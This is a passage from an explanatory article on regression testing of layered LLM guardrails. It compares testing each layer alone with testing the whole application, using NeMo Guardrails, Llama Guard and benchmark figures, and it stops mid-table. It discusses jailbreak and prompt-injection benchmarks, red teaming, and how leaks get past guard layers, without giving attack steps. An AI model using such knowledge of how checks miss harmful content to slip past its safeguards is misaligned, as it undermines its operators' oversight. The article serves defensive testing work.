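# Regression testing of layered LLM guardrails: each layer alone or the whole application

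## How layered guardrails work and what a regression test compares

Guardrails are checks that developers put around a large language model (LLM) to stop an application from acting on harmful requests or delivering harmful replies. Many applications run several in a row. One check screens the user's message, another keeps the conversation on permitted topics, and another screens the reply before the user sees it. In regression testing, an older practice from software engineering, a team makes a change and then re-runs cases with known correct outcomes to find anything that used to work and no longer does. Layered guardrails complicate this because the team could re-run the cases on each layer alone or on the whole application.

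A *layer* here is any part of the application that can stop, alter or refuse a request or a reply. This includes the *main model*, the LLM that writes the answer.

### One request, from the user to the reply

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers employees' questions from its handbook, and an employee asks how to report a manager for sexual harassment. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks to LLM applications, is a useful illustration of what happens next because it supports almost every kind of layer. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes the toolkit as a proxy between the user and the LLM. The message goes to the toolkit first, and the reply comes back through it. A configured check or rule is a *rail*.

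In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, input rails run first and can allow the employee's message, alter it (for example, by masking a phone number) or reject it. If they reject it, the employee gets a stock refusal and the request goes no further. Otherwise, the application looks up the relevant handbook passages, and retrieval rails can filter or rewrite them before they enter the main model's prompt.

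Dialogue rails then steer the conversation. The toolkit uses an LLM to give the message a short label describing its meaning, and checks whether the developer has written a rule for messages of that kind. For example, a developer can write a rule that politely deflects political questions. If the assistant can use tools, for instance to open a case with the HR department, execution rails control which actions it may run and with what inputs. The main model then writes a reply, which output rails allow, alter or reject before the employee sees the result.

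Few applications need guardrails at every point. Input and output rails are the most common, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, and some products screen only inputs or only outputs.

The order above is logical, but the steps can overlap in time. In version 0.22.0, NVIDIA added an option to run input rails while the main model is writing, which hides the delay that the rails would otherwise add. The main model may then draft a harmful answer to a request that the input rail rejects. Failure counts have to allow for such drafts, since they never reach anybody.

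### What Llama Guard does, and what NeMo Guardrails does with it

Some rails need only a few lines of ordinary code. For example, one of the sample rails in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* blocks any message over 100 words. Judging whether a message is harmful is harder, so developers often use a *guard model*, a second model that classifies a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe under a policy.

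Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made the first version from the smallest Llama 2 model, using 13,997 labelled pairs of prompts and replies, a quarter of which they kept for evaluation. The model's input contains a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model gives "safe" or "unsafe" as its output, and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.

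This design gives a team several ways to change a layer, some of them easy to overlook. The policy is part of the input, so editing its text changes what the guard model blocks. The probability of the first output word serves as a score, so the team can also change the blocking threshold. The same weights classify both prompts and replies, so if a team uses Llama Guard on both sides of the main model, a new version of the guard model changes two layers at once.

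Llama Guard only supplies a verdict. In the set-up in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, a NeMo rail calls the guard model and reads its verdict. If the verdict is unsafe, the rail has the assistant refuse and stops there. A correct verdict is therefore useless if the code around the model misreads it. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list a fix for this kind of problem in version 0.24.1, which lets content-safety rails parse the responses of Nemotron 3.5, another guard model.

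Choosing where to put the guard model involves a trade-off. An input check catches a bad request before the main model runs. An output check lets the main model try to answer a bad request safely, and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for the 2025 version, reports that in some internal tests input filtering lowered the rate of safety violations more than output filtering did, but also raised the overall refusal rate more.

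### Refusals and the system prompt

LLM developers train their models to decline harmful requests. Rebedea and colleagues call this protection "embedded" rails, to distinguish it from the "programmable" rails that their toolkit adds. They tested 100 harmful prompts that human annotators had rated among the most successful at eliciting inappropriate replies. With only embedded rails, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 blocked 24% of these prompts and gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93%. With input and output rails added, the figures were 97% and close to 99%.

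Both models are long out of date, and 100 prompts is a small set, but the comparison indicates that the main model is also a safety layer, possibly the strongest one. A team that swaps the main model therefore swaps that layer. It may also change other layers, because some rails use an LLM to judge whether a message is acceptable, and Red Hat's instructions allow that LLM to be the main model.

The system prompt is a layer for much the same reason. Developers place this standing instruction before every conversation, and it often specifies what the main model should decline. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* lists the system prompt of a sample HR assistant, the "ABC bot", as one of the bot's guardrails, along with the moderation and topic rails. NVIDIA also recommends measuring a version with only a system prompt as a baseline, to see what the other rails add.

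### Two kinds of test

A *component test* gives one layer its input directly and checks that layer's verdict. An *end-to-end test* sends a request to the whole application and checks only what the user would receive.

Red Hat's version of NeMo Guardrails has a separate entry point for each approach. One checks messages against the configured rails without generating a reply, and returns a status for each rail. For example, a message that contains an email address is returned as blocked, with the name of the rail that blocked it. Using this entry point with only one rail configured is a component test. The other entry point runs the input rails, the main model and the output rails, and returns the result.

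Published evaluations divide in a similar way. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports a component test. The firm gave 7,232 prompts to each of a range of guard models and scored the verdicts, with no assistant replies in the input and no main model in the loop. NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration* describes how to test the whole configuration. The team writes down policies and expected outcomes, runs a set of conversations through the configuration, and has a person or an LLM judge whether the responses comply. NVIDIA keeps separate benchmark tasks for individual rails.

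Either kind becomes a regression test when a team runs the same cases before and after a change and compares the results. A *regression* is a case that the application handled correctly before the change and handles worse after it, or a rate over many cases that worsens. The definition includes rates because LLM replies vary from run to run, so one changed reply may not be due to the change being tested. Rebedea and colleagues, for example, ran their safety checks with randomness turned off but let the main model's wording vary.

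An upgrade can improve a guardrail overall and still introduce a regression. Meta compared Llama Guard 4 with its predecessor as a filter on replies. On English text, the new version caught 4 percentage points more of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3 points fewer of the safe ones. Averaged over seven other languages, it caught 2 points fewer of the unsafe replies. A company whose staff also use those languages would miss this regression if it tested only in English.

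### Why benign cases belong in the test

An application that refuses every request would get full marks on a test made only of harmful requests. The test would not detect wrongful refusals, which are a risk for the employee with the harassment complaint because her question contains words that also appear in abusive messages. Under NVIDIA's policies, the ABC bot should not engage with toxic content, with an explicit exception for questions about harassment and other offences at work, which it should answer.

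Some test sets include both safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest, one of the three test sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 250 safe prompts full of words that people associate with unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. One of the datasets behind the ready-made rail benchmarks in Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) also contains both benign and malicious prompts.

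A single score for harmful and benign cases can be misleading. NVIDIA's main measure, the compliance rate, counts both the unsafe cases that the application blocked and the safe cases that it allowed, so it is close to plain accuracy. ToxicChat, another of the three sets, consists of real user prompts, of which roughly 7% are toxic, so a classifier that let everything through would score about 93% on it. Reporting two rates separately is safer. The *leak rate* is the share of harmful requests for which the assembled application delivers a harmful result, and the *false-refusal rate* is the share of benign requests that get no proper answer, whichever layer is responsible.

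### The HR assistant in numbers

In this example, the invented HR assistant has three layers (an input classifier, the main model with its system prompt, and an output classifier) and receives 1,000 harmful requests. The figures are also invented, for simplicity. The input classifier lets 100 requests through. The main model answers 20 of those harmfully and handles the other 80 safely. The output classifier stops 15 of the harmful answers, and the other 5 reach the user.

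| Layer | Harmful cases that reach it | Harmful cases that get past it | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Main model | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Output classifier | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The last column holds *conditional miss rates*: the share of harmful cases that a layer fails to stop among those that earlier layers let through. Multiplied together, they give the leak rate exactly:

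100/1,000 × 20/100 × 5/20 = 5/1,000 = 0.5%

The 100 in the first fraction's numerator cancels the 100 in the second's denominator, and the 20s cancel in the same way. The product is correct without any assumption about how the layers relate to one another, because each rate is calculated from exactly the cases that the previous layer passed on.

The test by Rebedea and colleagues had this nested form. Only prompts that the input rail did not flag went on to the main model, and only its replies to those went on to the output rail. With text-davinci-003, 13 of the 100 harmful prompts got through when the input rail worked alone, and 3 got through with both rails. If the same 13 came up in both runs, the output rail missed 3 out of 13, or about 23%, and 13% times 23% gives back the 3%. (A rate based on 13 cases is a rough one.)

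A layer's plain *miss rate*, by contrast, is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop when a team tests it alone. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies in Meta's own test, a miss rate of 31%. A team can't substitute that 31% for the 25% in the table, because the replies that get past the HR assistant's first two layers may be harder or easier for a guard model than Meta's test cases. The two rates are the same only for the input classifier, because no layer comes before it.

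If the company now replaces its output classifier or rewrites two lines of the system prompt, it can re-test that part alone, or re-test only the assembled assistant with the same 1,000 harmful requests and a set of benign ones. It can also run the whole assistant and keep a trace, which records each layer's input and decision. The best choice depends on whether the layers miss the same cases, whether changing one layer alters how the others behave, which kind of test detects a regression, and how the team can find the layer that caused it.

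## The case for testing each layer alone

Software teams faced the same choice long before guardrails existed. Wacker (2015) argued in *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, a post on Google's testing blog, that a team should rely mainly on small tests of individual parts. His example was a composite of projects that he and other testers had seen go wrong.

In his story, a team building an online document editor runs its end-to-end tests every night and can't call the new features finished until 90% of the tests pass. One day before the deadline, sign-in breaks and only 5% pass, because nearly every test begins by signing in. The next day, only 4% pass because of a partner team's faulty build. Then somebody breaks saving. The developers spend most of a day working out whether the fault is in the frontend or the backend, and half of the next day finding where in the frontend it is. A hardware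 failure ruins another night's results. The team finds smaller bugs only after fixing the large ones, and it finishes a week late.

Wacker acknowledges that these end-to-end tests caught real bugs, but he judges a test by how much it helps developers fix bugs, because users benefit when bugs are fixed. A test should therefore be fast and reliable, and should isolate the failure. Tests of single units do well on all three. He considers a tenth of a second slow for a unit test, and when one fails, the developer has only that unit to search. He would still keep some end-to-end tests, and as a first guess at the right mix, he gives Google's suggestion of 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests (which run a few parts together) and 10% end-to-end tests.

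That story is a composite, not measured data, but other Google engineers describe the same costs. Bender (2016), in *What Makes a Good End-to-End Test?*, calls end-to-end tests "slower, more flaky, and more expensive to maintain", but still considers them necessary alongside other tests. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, a chapter of a Google book on software engineering, adds that the engineer who owns a unit also owns its tests, but a test that spans many units may have no clear owner. Nobody is then responsible for finding out why it failed.

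Most of this applies to guardrails. A company that replaces its output classifier can re-test that layer in minutes, without paying for the main model to generate replies. A classifier that runs without randomness should also give the same verdict on the same text each time, whereas the main model's wording may vary. And if a verdict is wrong, the company knows which layer produced it.

Output checks are also easier to test alone, because harmful requests rarely lead to harmful replies. In the HR assistant example, only 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests produced a harmful answer for the output classifier to judge. At that rate, the company would have to send 50,000 harmful requests through the application to test the classifier on 1,000 harmful answers. A component test can give the classifier 1,000 harmful answers directly, including kinds that the current main model rarely writes. Those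 kinds are worth testing because the next main model may write them more often.

One way to test a guardrail component is to replace the models with a script, which tests the code and configuration that connect them. The other is to run the real classifier on labelled cases, which tests whether it classifies them correctly.

### Testing the wiring with a scripted model

NeMo Guardrails includes tools for testing the wiring, and NVIDIA's *Testing Your Guardrails Configuration* explains the two main ones. `FakeLLMModel` takes the place of an LLM and returns responses the developer wrote in advance. `TestChat` connects this fake model to a guardrails application, sends a message and compares the reply with the one the developer expects.

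The developer loads a guardrails configuration and supplies a list of scripted responses. Each time the application calls the LLM, a stand-in returns the next response on the list. If the list runs out, the stand-in raises an error and the test fails. `TestChat` then checks that the reply matches the expected text exactly. If it doesn't, the failure message includes the actual reply.

A wiring test runs the whole chain of rails without the LLM, so it is closer to one of Wacker's integration tests than to a unit test. Graves reports that configuration changes are the leading cause of major outages at Google, and that unit tests alone can't show whether a program and its configuration are compatible. A wiring test can load the same configuration files that the team deploys, so it can catch some of the incompatibilities that unit tests miss.

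For an example, suppose the HR assistant has a single output rail, which uses the same LLM as the main model. Each request then needs two LLM calls. The first writes a draft, and the second answers yes or no to the question of whether to block it. The developer could script three cases:

| Case | Scripted draft | Scripted verdict | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Where to find the holiday form | "No" | The draft |
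| B | A named colleague's salary | "Yes" | The stock refusal |
| C | A named colleague's salary | "Yes", then a sentence of explanation | The stock refusal |

Cases A and B check that the rail acts on the verdict. Case C checks that the rail can still read the verdict when the LLM adds words to it. NVIDIA has fixed a fault of this kind in the parsing of Nemotron 3.5's responses.

The stand-in also counts its calls (`inference_count` in NVIDIA's code reference). If a colleague accidentally deletes the output rail from the configuration, Case A still passes on its text, because a harmless draft reaches the employee with or without a check, but the count falls from two to one. An unexpected extra call exhausts the list and stops the test. NVIDIA advises developers to treat this as a real bug, since a rule may have looped or a prompt template may now trigger an additional call.

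Some faults change neither the reply nor the count. If somebody shortens the rail's prompt and loses the sentence that forbids disclosing salaries, case B still passes because the scripted answer is "Yes" regardless. The developer can catch this by using the application's `explain()` method to check that the second prompt it sent contains the sentence about salaries.

The developer can also simulate an outage with the `llm_exception` option, which makes the stand-in raise a chosen error on every call. The test then checks how the application responds. In this example, the first call would fail and the assistant would never write a draft, so the option can't show what happens when the main model answers and only the check is down. That outage is arguably more dangerous, because badly written code might send the reply out unchecked. Testing it would take a custom stand-in that fails on the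 second call. Applications that stream their replies piece by piece also need a separate test, because `TestChat` compares only complete replies.

A passing wiring test doesn't show whether the output check is any good. The developer wrote the verdicts, so all three cases would pass even if the real LLM judged drafts at random.

Scripts can also go out of date. Graves warns that engineers often write stand-ins for parts that somebody else built, and may misunderstand how those parts behave. If the real part changes, nothing alerts them to update the stand-in. NVIDIA maintains the `FakeLLMModel` code, but the team writes the responses. If a new guard model words its verdicts differently, tests that use the old script will still pass while the live rail parses the new verdicts incorrectly. A team can reduce this risk by copying its scripted verdicts from a recent run of the real model and replacing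 them at each upgrade.

### Testing judgement on labelled cases

A judgement test runs the real classifier on cases with known correct verdicts. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* takes a team's guardrail configuration and a file of cases, each containing a text and a list of which guardrails it should trigger. In OpenAI's sample case, a message with an email address should trigger the check for personal data but not the moderation check. Because the labels name individual guardrails, the team can trace each error to a particular check.

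The tool covers three stages, which OpenAI calls pre-flight, input and output. OpenAI recommends evaluating one stage at a time, because a combined run needs labels for every guardrail in all three stages. The team can test guardrails that consider a whole conversation either once over the full history or turn by turn.

The basic results are precision, recall and F1. *Recall* is the share of cases a check should block that it does block, so recall and the miss rate add up to 100%. *Precision* is the share of its blocks that were correct. F1 combines the two into one number:

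F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A benchmark mode compares different models in the same guardrail. It measures latency, precision at set levels of recall, and ROC AUC, which helps to distinguish a worse model from a badly chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks a text, catches more harmful texts but also blocks more benign ones. The ROC curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses.

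If an engineer changes only the threshold, precision and recall can change but the AUC stays the same. If the AUC falls after a model upgrade, the new model is worse at ranking harmful texts above benign ones, and adjusting the threshold won't fix that. A team therefore needs the AUC to compare models, and precision and recall at the threshold in use to see what users will experience.

Red Hat described a similar test for NeMo rails in September 2026. It uses EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform, with an add-on for NeMo Guardrails that has two built-in benchmarks. One covers toxicity and profanity, and the other covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to override an application's instructions or an LLM's safeguards. The settings specify which dataset labels mean the rail should block a prompt and which mean it should let the prompt pass.

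Red Hat ran the second benchmark on two input rails: a list of suspicious phrases and a DeBERTa classifier, a small model fine-tuned to detect prompt injection.

| Measure | Phrase list | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked (recall) | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Benign prompts allowed | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Median time per verdict | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |

On a laptop, the first run took about a minute and the second just under three. Red Hat developed both rails without an LLM, a GPU or cloud resources. A company considering this replacement would learn quickly that it greatly improves recall and adds about 30 milliseconds to the median latency. An end-to-end test might have made the phrase list look much better than it is, because the main model would have refused some of the prompts that the list missed.

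### A judgement test for an output check

The dataset in Red Hat's example contains prompts but no replies, so it suits input checks. The fact-checking test in NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* is a better example to follow for an output check. NVIDIA provides separate evaluation commands for dialogue, fact-checking, moderation and hallucination rails. The basic fact-checking rail uses an LLM to judge whether a passage of evidence supports an answer. In the HR assistant, the evidence would be the relevant part of the handbook.

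NVIDIA took 100 questions, each with a correct answer and a supporting passage, and created an incorrect answer for each. This gave the rail 100 answers to allow and 100 to block, without needing a main model to produce 100 mistakes. The results below are from November 2023 and both LLMs are obsolete, but the pattern is still useful. Recall and precision are calculated from NVIDIA's figures, with blocking unsupported answers as the goal.

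| LLM that judges the answers | Supported answers blocked | Unsupported answers blocked | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 8 of 100 | 69 of 100 | 69% | 90% | 80.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 30 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 93% | 76% | 81.5% |

For example, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct blocked 77 answers, of which 69 deserved it, and 69/77 is about 90%.

Suppose a company switched the rail's model from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to text-davinci-003. The rail's accuracy would rise by one point, so a team that looked only at accuracy would approve the change. But employees would notice a large regression, because the rail would block 30% of sound answers instead of 8%. It would also let through only 7% of unsupported answers instead of 31%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the application. Testing the rail alone reveals both effects and shows that they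 come from the rail, because the main model had no part in the test.

NVIDIA's test of dialogue rails goes further and locates faults inside a layer by separately scoring how well the LLM labels the user's intent, chooses the next step and writes the message. On 231 banking questions, text-davinci-003 gave the right intent label 77% of the time and gpt-3.5-turbo only 38%. NVIDIA observed that gpt-3.5-turbo tended to vary the wording of its labels. When the test accepted the most similar known label instead of requiring an exact match, gpt-3.5-turbo's score rose to 73%. A team could use the separate scores to find the faulty step and a simple fix, whereas the final replies alone would have shown only that something was wrong.

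Not every tool for testing one rail can give it a fixed input. NVIDIA's moderation command can evaluate the output rail without the input rail, but its data file has one prompt per line and no place for a ready-made reply. To test the output rail on a collection of harmful replies, a team would need its own script or a tool like OpenAI's, which accepts any text as a test case.

### Public test sets and the application's own traffic

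Public datasets are convenient because they are already labelled. They can also be misleading, because an application's users may write quite differently from the people whose text is in the dataset.

A guard model's measured performance can vary widely with the dataset. In NVIDIA's January 2024 results for Llama Guard as an input rail, recall was 0.66 on OpenAI's moderation test set and 0.44 on ToxicChat, which means it missed about a third of the harmful prompts in the first set and more than half in the second. Its accuracy was still higher on ToxicChat, at 94% compared with 82%, because harmful prompts are much rarer there.

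Precision transfers especially poorly from one dataset to another. NVIDIA also tested a rail that asked gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to judge each prompt. Its precision was 0.47 on the OpenAI set and 0.16 on ToxicChat. The published figures imply that the rail wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign prompts in the OpenAI set but only about 35% of those in ToxicChat. Its precision still fell, because ToxicChat has far more benign prompts for each harmful one. An HR assistant may receive an even smaller share of harmful messages, so a guard model's published precision is a poor guide to what share of its blocks there would be mistakes.

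Benchmarking also requires choosing a policy. In its comparison of guard models, Artificial Analysis wrote a broad safety policy for each type of model that accepts one at runtime, and used it unchanged on all three datasets. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a company that edits the policy to allow questions about harassment at work is no longer running the configuration that was scored. One of the three datasets, WildGuardTest, also includes replies labeled for harmfulness, which a team could use to test an output check.

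Hand-picked cases have the opposite weakness, because they can make a problem look more common than it is. In Red Hat's manual test, its phrase list blocked all four benign prompts in one group, including a question about how to turn off a webcam filter. But Red Hat had chosen those four to show what could go wrong, and the same list blocked only about 3% of benign prompts in the much larger benchmark. More generally, Graves says that test data engineers write by hand tends to cover a narrow range of cases and reflect its author's biases. Data copied from production is more realistic.

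The natural response is to build test sets from the application's own traffic. EvalHub can be set to use other labelled datasets, and OpenAI's tool accepts any file in the right format. Public sets are still a useful supplement, particularly for harmful cases that the application has rarely met. They are also safer for regression testing than for predicting performance, because regression testing compares scores on the same set before and after a change. A fall in recall from 0.66 to 0.50 on a public set is a warning even if neither figure matches recall on live traffic. But a stable score on a public set can't rule out a regression on cases that the set lacks.

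### Judging a check apart from the model that writes the replies

Testing an output check on stored replies assumes that one can judge the check separately from the model that writes the replies. Few evaluations spell this out, but Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, do. They define the text that a user receives as

y′ = G(M(y|x))

where x is the prompt, M is the main model, y is its reply and G is a guardrail that accepts, alters or suppresses the reply. They say that this treats the guardrail as separate from generation, which allows them to evaluate its effects independently of how M behaves. In their procedure, the model writes a reply to each prompt, and every guardrail then judges that same reply. No guardrail can score better because it happened to get easier text.

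The assumption is reasonable for a single verdict. If an output classifier reads only the reply and runs without randomness, its verdict on a given reply doesn't depend on which model wrote it. A single component test can therefore show how that version of the classifier will always handle that reply.

Rates are more complicated. Kuamr and colleagues describe residual risk in words as the probability that the model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it. Their formula is narrower: it gives the probability that the guardrail accepts a text, given that the text is harmful. The two are related as follows:

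P(harmful and accepted) = P(harmful) × P(accepted | harmful)

A component test estimates the last factor. How often the main model writes something harmful has to come from somewhere else.

Even the last factor can change without any change to the guardrail. Suppose an output classifier misses 10% of abusive replies and 50% of replies that disclose confidential information. If 90% of the main model's harmful replies are abusive and 10% are disclosures, the classifier misses 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14% of them. If a new main model produces equal numbers of each, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%, even though the classifier would still label any particular reply the same way.

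Component testing can handle this, at least for output checks, if the team reports the miss rate for each type of harmful reply, as in the example, and recalculates the average whenever the mix changes. The team needs only a sample of the new model's harmful replies to estimate the mix, and can keep using its large labelled set to measure the classifier. This works as long as the types are narrow enough that the new model's abusive replies, for example, are about as hard to detect as the old model's.

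The assumption is weaker for checks that run before the main model. The formula places the guardrail after generation, where it can't influence what the model writes. An input rail that masks a phone number or rewrites a message changes x, so the reply may change too. Testing only the rail's verdict wouldn't show how.

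## The case for testing only the assembled application

The case for relying on end-to-end tests alone starts from the premise that a company should judge its application by what the application delivers. The employee with the harassment complaint gets either useful advice or a refusal. She never sees a classifier's output, and if she gets a refusal, she has no reason to care which layer caused it.

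Some research on attacks uses this standard. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the guardrail lets it through and the main model produces harmful content. They therefore report both an attack success rate, which describes the main model and guardrail together, and a pass guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks the guardrail accepts. The first is much like the leak rate, and the second is much like the miss rate.

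A classifier's miss rate can rise while the application's leak rate stays the same. In the HR assistant example, the input classifier let through 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 5 harmful answers reached users. Suppose a cheaper classifier lets through the same 100 and another 50, and the main model safely declines all of the extra 50. The miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, which a component test would report as a regression, but the leak rate is still 0.5%.

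One argument for dropping component tests altogether is that their results shouldn't affect whether a company releases an update. The company shouldn't release an update that gives users harmful answers, however well each layer scored alone, and a poor score for one layer is no reason to hold the update back if users get the right answers.

The argument holds only if the end-to-end cases are representative of what users and attackers will send. The extra 50 requests now have one fewer layer to stop them. If attackers find similar requests that the main model answers harmfully, the company will have been wrong to ignore the 15%.

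### Attackers and the parts around the model

Attackers also face the whole application and can exploit weaknesses in any part of it. The best-known evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or ordinary users and look for ways the application can fail. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 such operations at Microsoft. They warn that an attack on a model alone may not work against a product built on that model, and that testers who ignore other parts, such as input filters and databases, will probably miss important vulnerabilities.

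In one operation, Microsoft's team combined weaknesses in several parts of a system to extract private user data. In another, it found an outdated video-processing component that could have given an attacker access to internal resources. A company could have tested its main model and every guard model thoroughly without discovering that problem.

In Microsoft's report, Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend repeated rounds of testing and fixing, and note that a fix may introduce new risks. This is a good reason to re-test the whole application after changing one part.

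But the report is about red teaming, which looks for failures that nobody has listed yet, whereas regression testing re-runs known cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking for similar reasons, and consider both useful. They recommend attacking whole systems, but they don't recommend that product teams stop testing the parts.

### Tests that outlive the layers

End-to-end tests also match the way companies write their rules. A company might decide that its assistant must not disclose salaries, but it is unlikely to have a view on whether the system prompt or the output classifier should prevent this. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight et al., 2025) argues that testing against clear product safety specifications should take priority over testing against abstract social biases or ethical principles. An end-to-end test can express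 such a specification directly. For the salary rule, an employee asks for a colleague's salary, and the test passes if the assistant declines.

That test case remains valid however the company changes the layers, whether it replaces the output classifier, combines two guard models into one, or removes the topic check because a new main model follows the system prompt well enough. Component tests go out of date sooner. Deleting a layer makes its tests useless, and replacing a guard model may require new scripted verdicts. If the new model uses different categories, somebody also has to relabel the cases.

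A company that keeps the same test suite for years can compare this month's application with last year's, even if every layer has changed.

### NVIDIA's policy-based method

NVIDIA's method for evaluating a whole guardrails configuration follows this reasoning. It begins with policies, each of which describes one aspect of how the application should behave. NVIDIA recommends that experts write these by hand, in simple sentences or numbered rules. Four of the policies for the ABC bot, its sample HR assistant, are:

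| Policy | Required behaviour | Interactions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | Stay polite and don't engage with toxic content, but do answer questions about harassment and other offences at work | All |
| On-topic | Answer questions about the employee handbook, allow small talk, and otherwise refuse or refer the user to a manager | All |
| HR questions | Answer any question that the handbook covers, without important inconsistencies with the reference answer | Only those written for this policy |
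| Chit-chat | Respond to greetings and questions about the bot's abilities, and steer longer chat back to work | Only those written for this policy |

None of the four mentions a layer.

The team then collects interactions, which are messages or longer conversations paired with an expected output. This can be a refusal, a general description of a good reply ("Greet back the user"), or a message for the reply to resemble. Several inputs can share one expected output, so the team can add a new wording of a harmful request in a single line. NVIDIA prefers real data from users or experts, but it successfully generated synthetic interactions for the chit-chat and HR policies, and it advises teams to remove any synthetic ones that are incorrect or too easy.

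In NVIDIA's samples of longer conversations, the test data includes the earlier assistant replies, and the judge is instructed to evaluate only the last reply. This makes the test repeatable, since both versions of the application continue the same conversation. But a new main model might have answered the first message differently, so the test may cover a conversation that would never have happened with that model.

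Next, the team runs all the interactions through the application, and an LLM judges the replies. For each policy, the judge receives the policy's text, the interaction and any expected output. It gives a reason, then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply complies. If the team allows it, the judge can answer "n/a" when the policy doesn't apply.

Judges make mistakes, so NVIDIA recommends running the judge several times on the same replies and having people label at least the interactions where its answers differ. A judge can also be consistently wrong, which repeated runs won't reveal, so NVIDIA also recommends comparing the judge's answers for each policy with a small set of human labels.

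The judge's prompt needs checking too. NVIDIA's documentation has two sample prompts with a setting that controls whether the judge may answer "n/a". One has the setting reversed, so the judge may answer "n/a" only when the team has turned that option off. A team that copied this prompt could get a different score without any change to the application.

### How the compliance rate works

The *compliance rate* for a policy is

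compliance rate = interactions that comply / interactions to which the policy applies

The *general compliance rate* is a weighted average of the rates for all the policies. The weights can matter a lot. Suppose the on-topic policy applies to 200 interactions, of which 190 (95%) comply, and the HR policy applies to 40, of which 30 (75%) comply. The general rate is 85% with equal weights, but 220/240, or about 92%, if each policy is weighted by its number of interactions. A team that uses this rate for regression testing should therefore set the weights before the first run and keep them.

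Even with fixed weights, a general rate can hide a regression. If an update raises the on-topic rate from 95% to 100% and lowers the HR rate from 75% to 70%, the equally weighted average stays at 85%, even though more employees get wrong answers about the handbook. NVIDIA recommends also looking at the rate for each policy and at specific interactions. The most useful output of a regression test is probably the list of interactions that complied before the update but not after.

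The method also measures cost, including the number of LLM calls, the tokens they use and the delay. To keep delays comparable between runs, NVIDIA's tool can estimate them with a formula:

expected latency = fixed time + prompt tokens × time per prompt token + output tokens × time per output token

With NVIDIA's sample values for Llama 3.1 8B, a check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 5 would take 0.25 + 1,000 × 0.0001 + 5 × 0.008 = 0.39 seconds. The estimate ignores network delays and server load, which helps a team compare two configurations fairly. The team still has to time the live application to learn how long users wait.

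### The ABC bot experiment

NVIDIA applied the method to the ABC bot in *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*. It built an in-house set of 215 interactions, about 10% of them multi-turn, and then tested four configurations, each adding checks to the previous one. The main model in NVIDIA's sample configuration is Llama 3.1 70B.

| Configuration | Published rate | Gain over previous row | Average latency |
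|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and knowledge base only | 75.0% | – | 0.91 s |
| With content-safety checks on inputs and outputs | 83.0% | 8.0 points | 1.29 s |
| With jailbreak detection as well | 89.1% | 6.1 points | 1.36 s |
| With topic control as well | 98.9% | 9.8 points | 1.44 s |

The full set of checks added 0.53 seconds to the average reply, and most of that came with the content-safety checks. NVIDIA considers this delay acceptable. A company deciding whether to use these guardrails would want this result because it compares whole configurations on both behaviour and delay, which separate scores for three guard models wouldn't have done.

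It is unclear exactly what the published rate measures, because NVIDIA's text refers to a compliance rate but the column in its results table is labeled "Policy violations detected (%)". Wrongful refusals lower a compliance rate but not a detection rate, so a bot that refused every question about the handbook could still have a detection rate of 98.9%.

The figures are probably compliance rates. The first configuration has no separate checks to detect anything, so its 75% makes sense if the system prompt and the main model's own refusals produced compliant replies. Each figure may be an average over policies, like the general compliance rate, because no whole number of interactions out of 215 gives any of the four published rates. For example, the 75.0%, which NVIDIA gives as 75.01%, would be 161.3 interactions. If these are compliance rates, the share of non-compliant behaviour fell from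 about 25% to about 1%.

NVIDIA tested its own guardrails, using policies it chose and interactions it assembled. Even if it did so honestly, the test may favour guardrails designed for the kinds of request it contains. The test is also small, and each of its 215 interactions changes the result by almost half a percentage point. An independent team with different interactions might find a smaller gain, and a newer main model might start well above 75%.

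The gains in the table also don't measure how good each layer is, because they could be quite different if the layers were added in another order. Topic control's gain, the largest at 9.8 points, is only what it added after all the other checks were in place.

Suppose a bot with only a system prompt gets 25 of 100 interactions wrong. Content-safety checks alone would correct 10 of these, and topic control alone would correct 16, including 6 of the same 10.

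| Order of addition | Gain from content safety | Gain from topic control | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety first | 10 | 10 | 20 |
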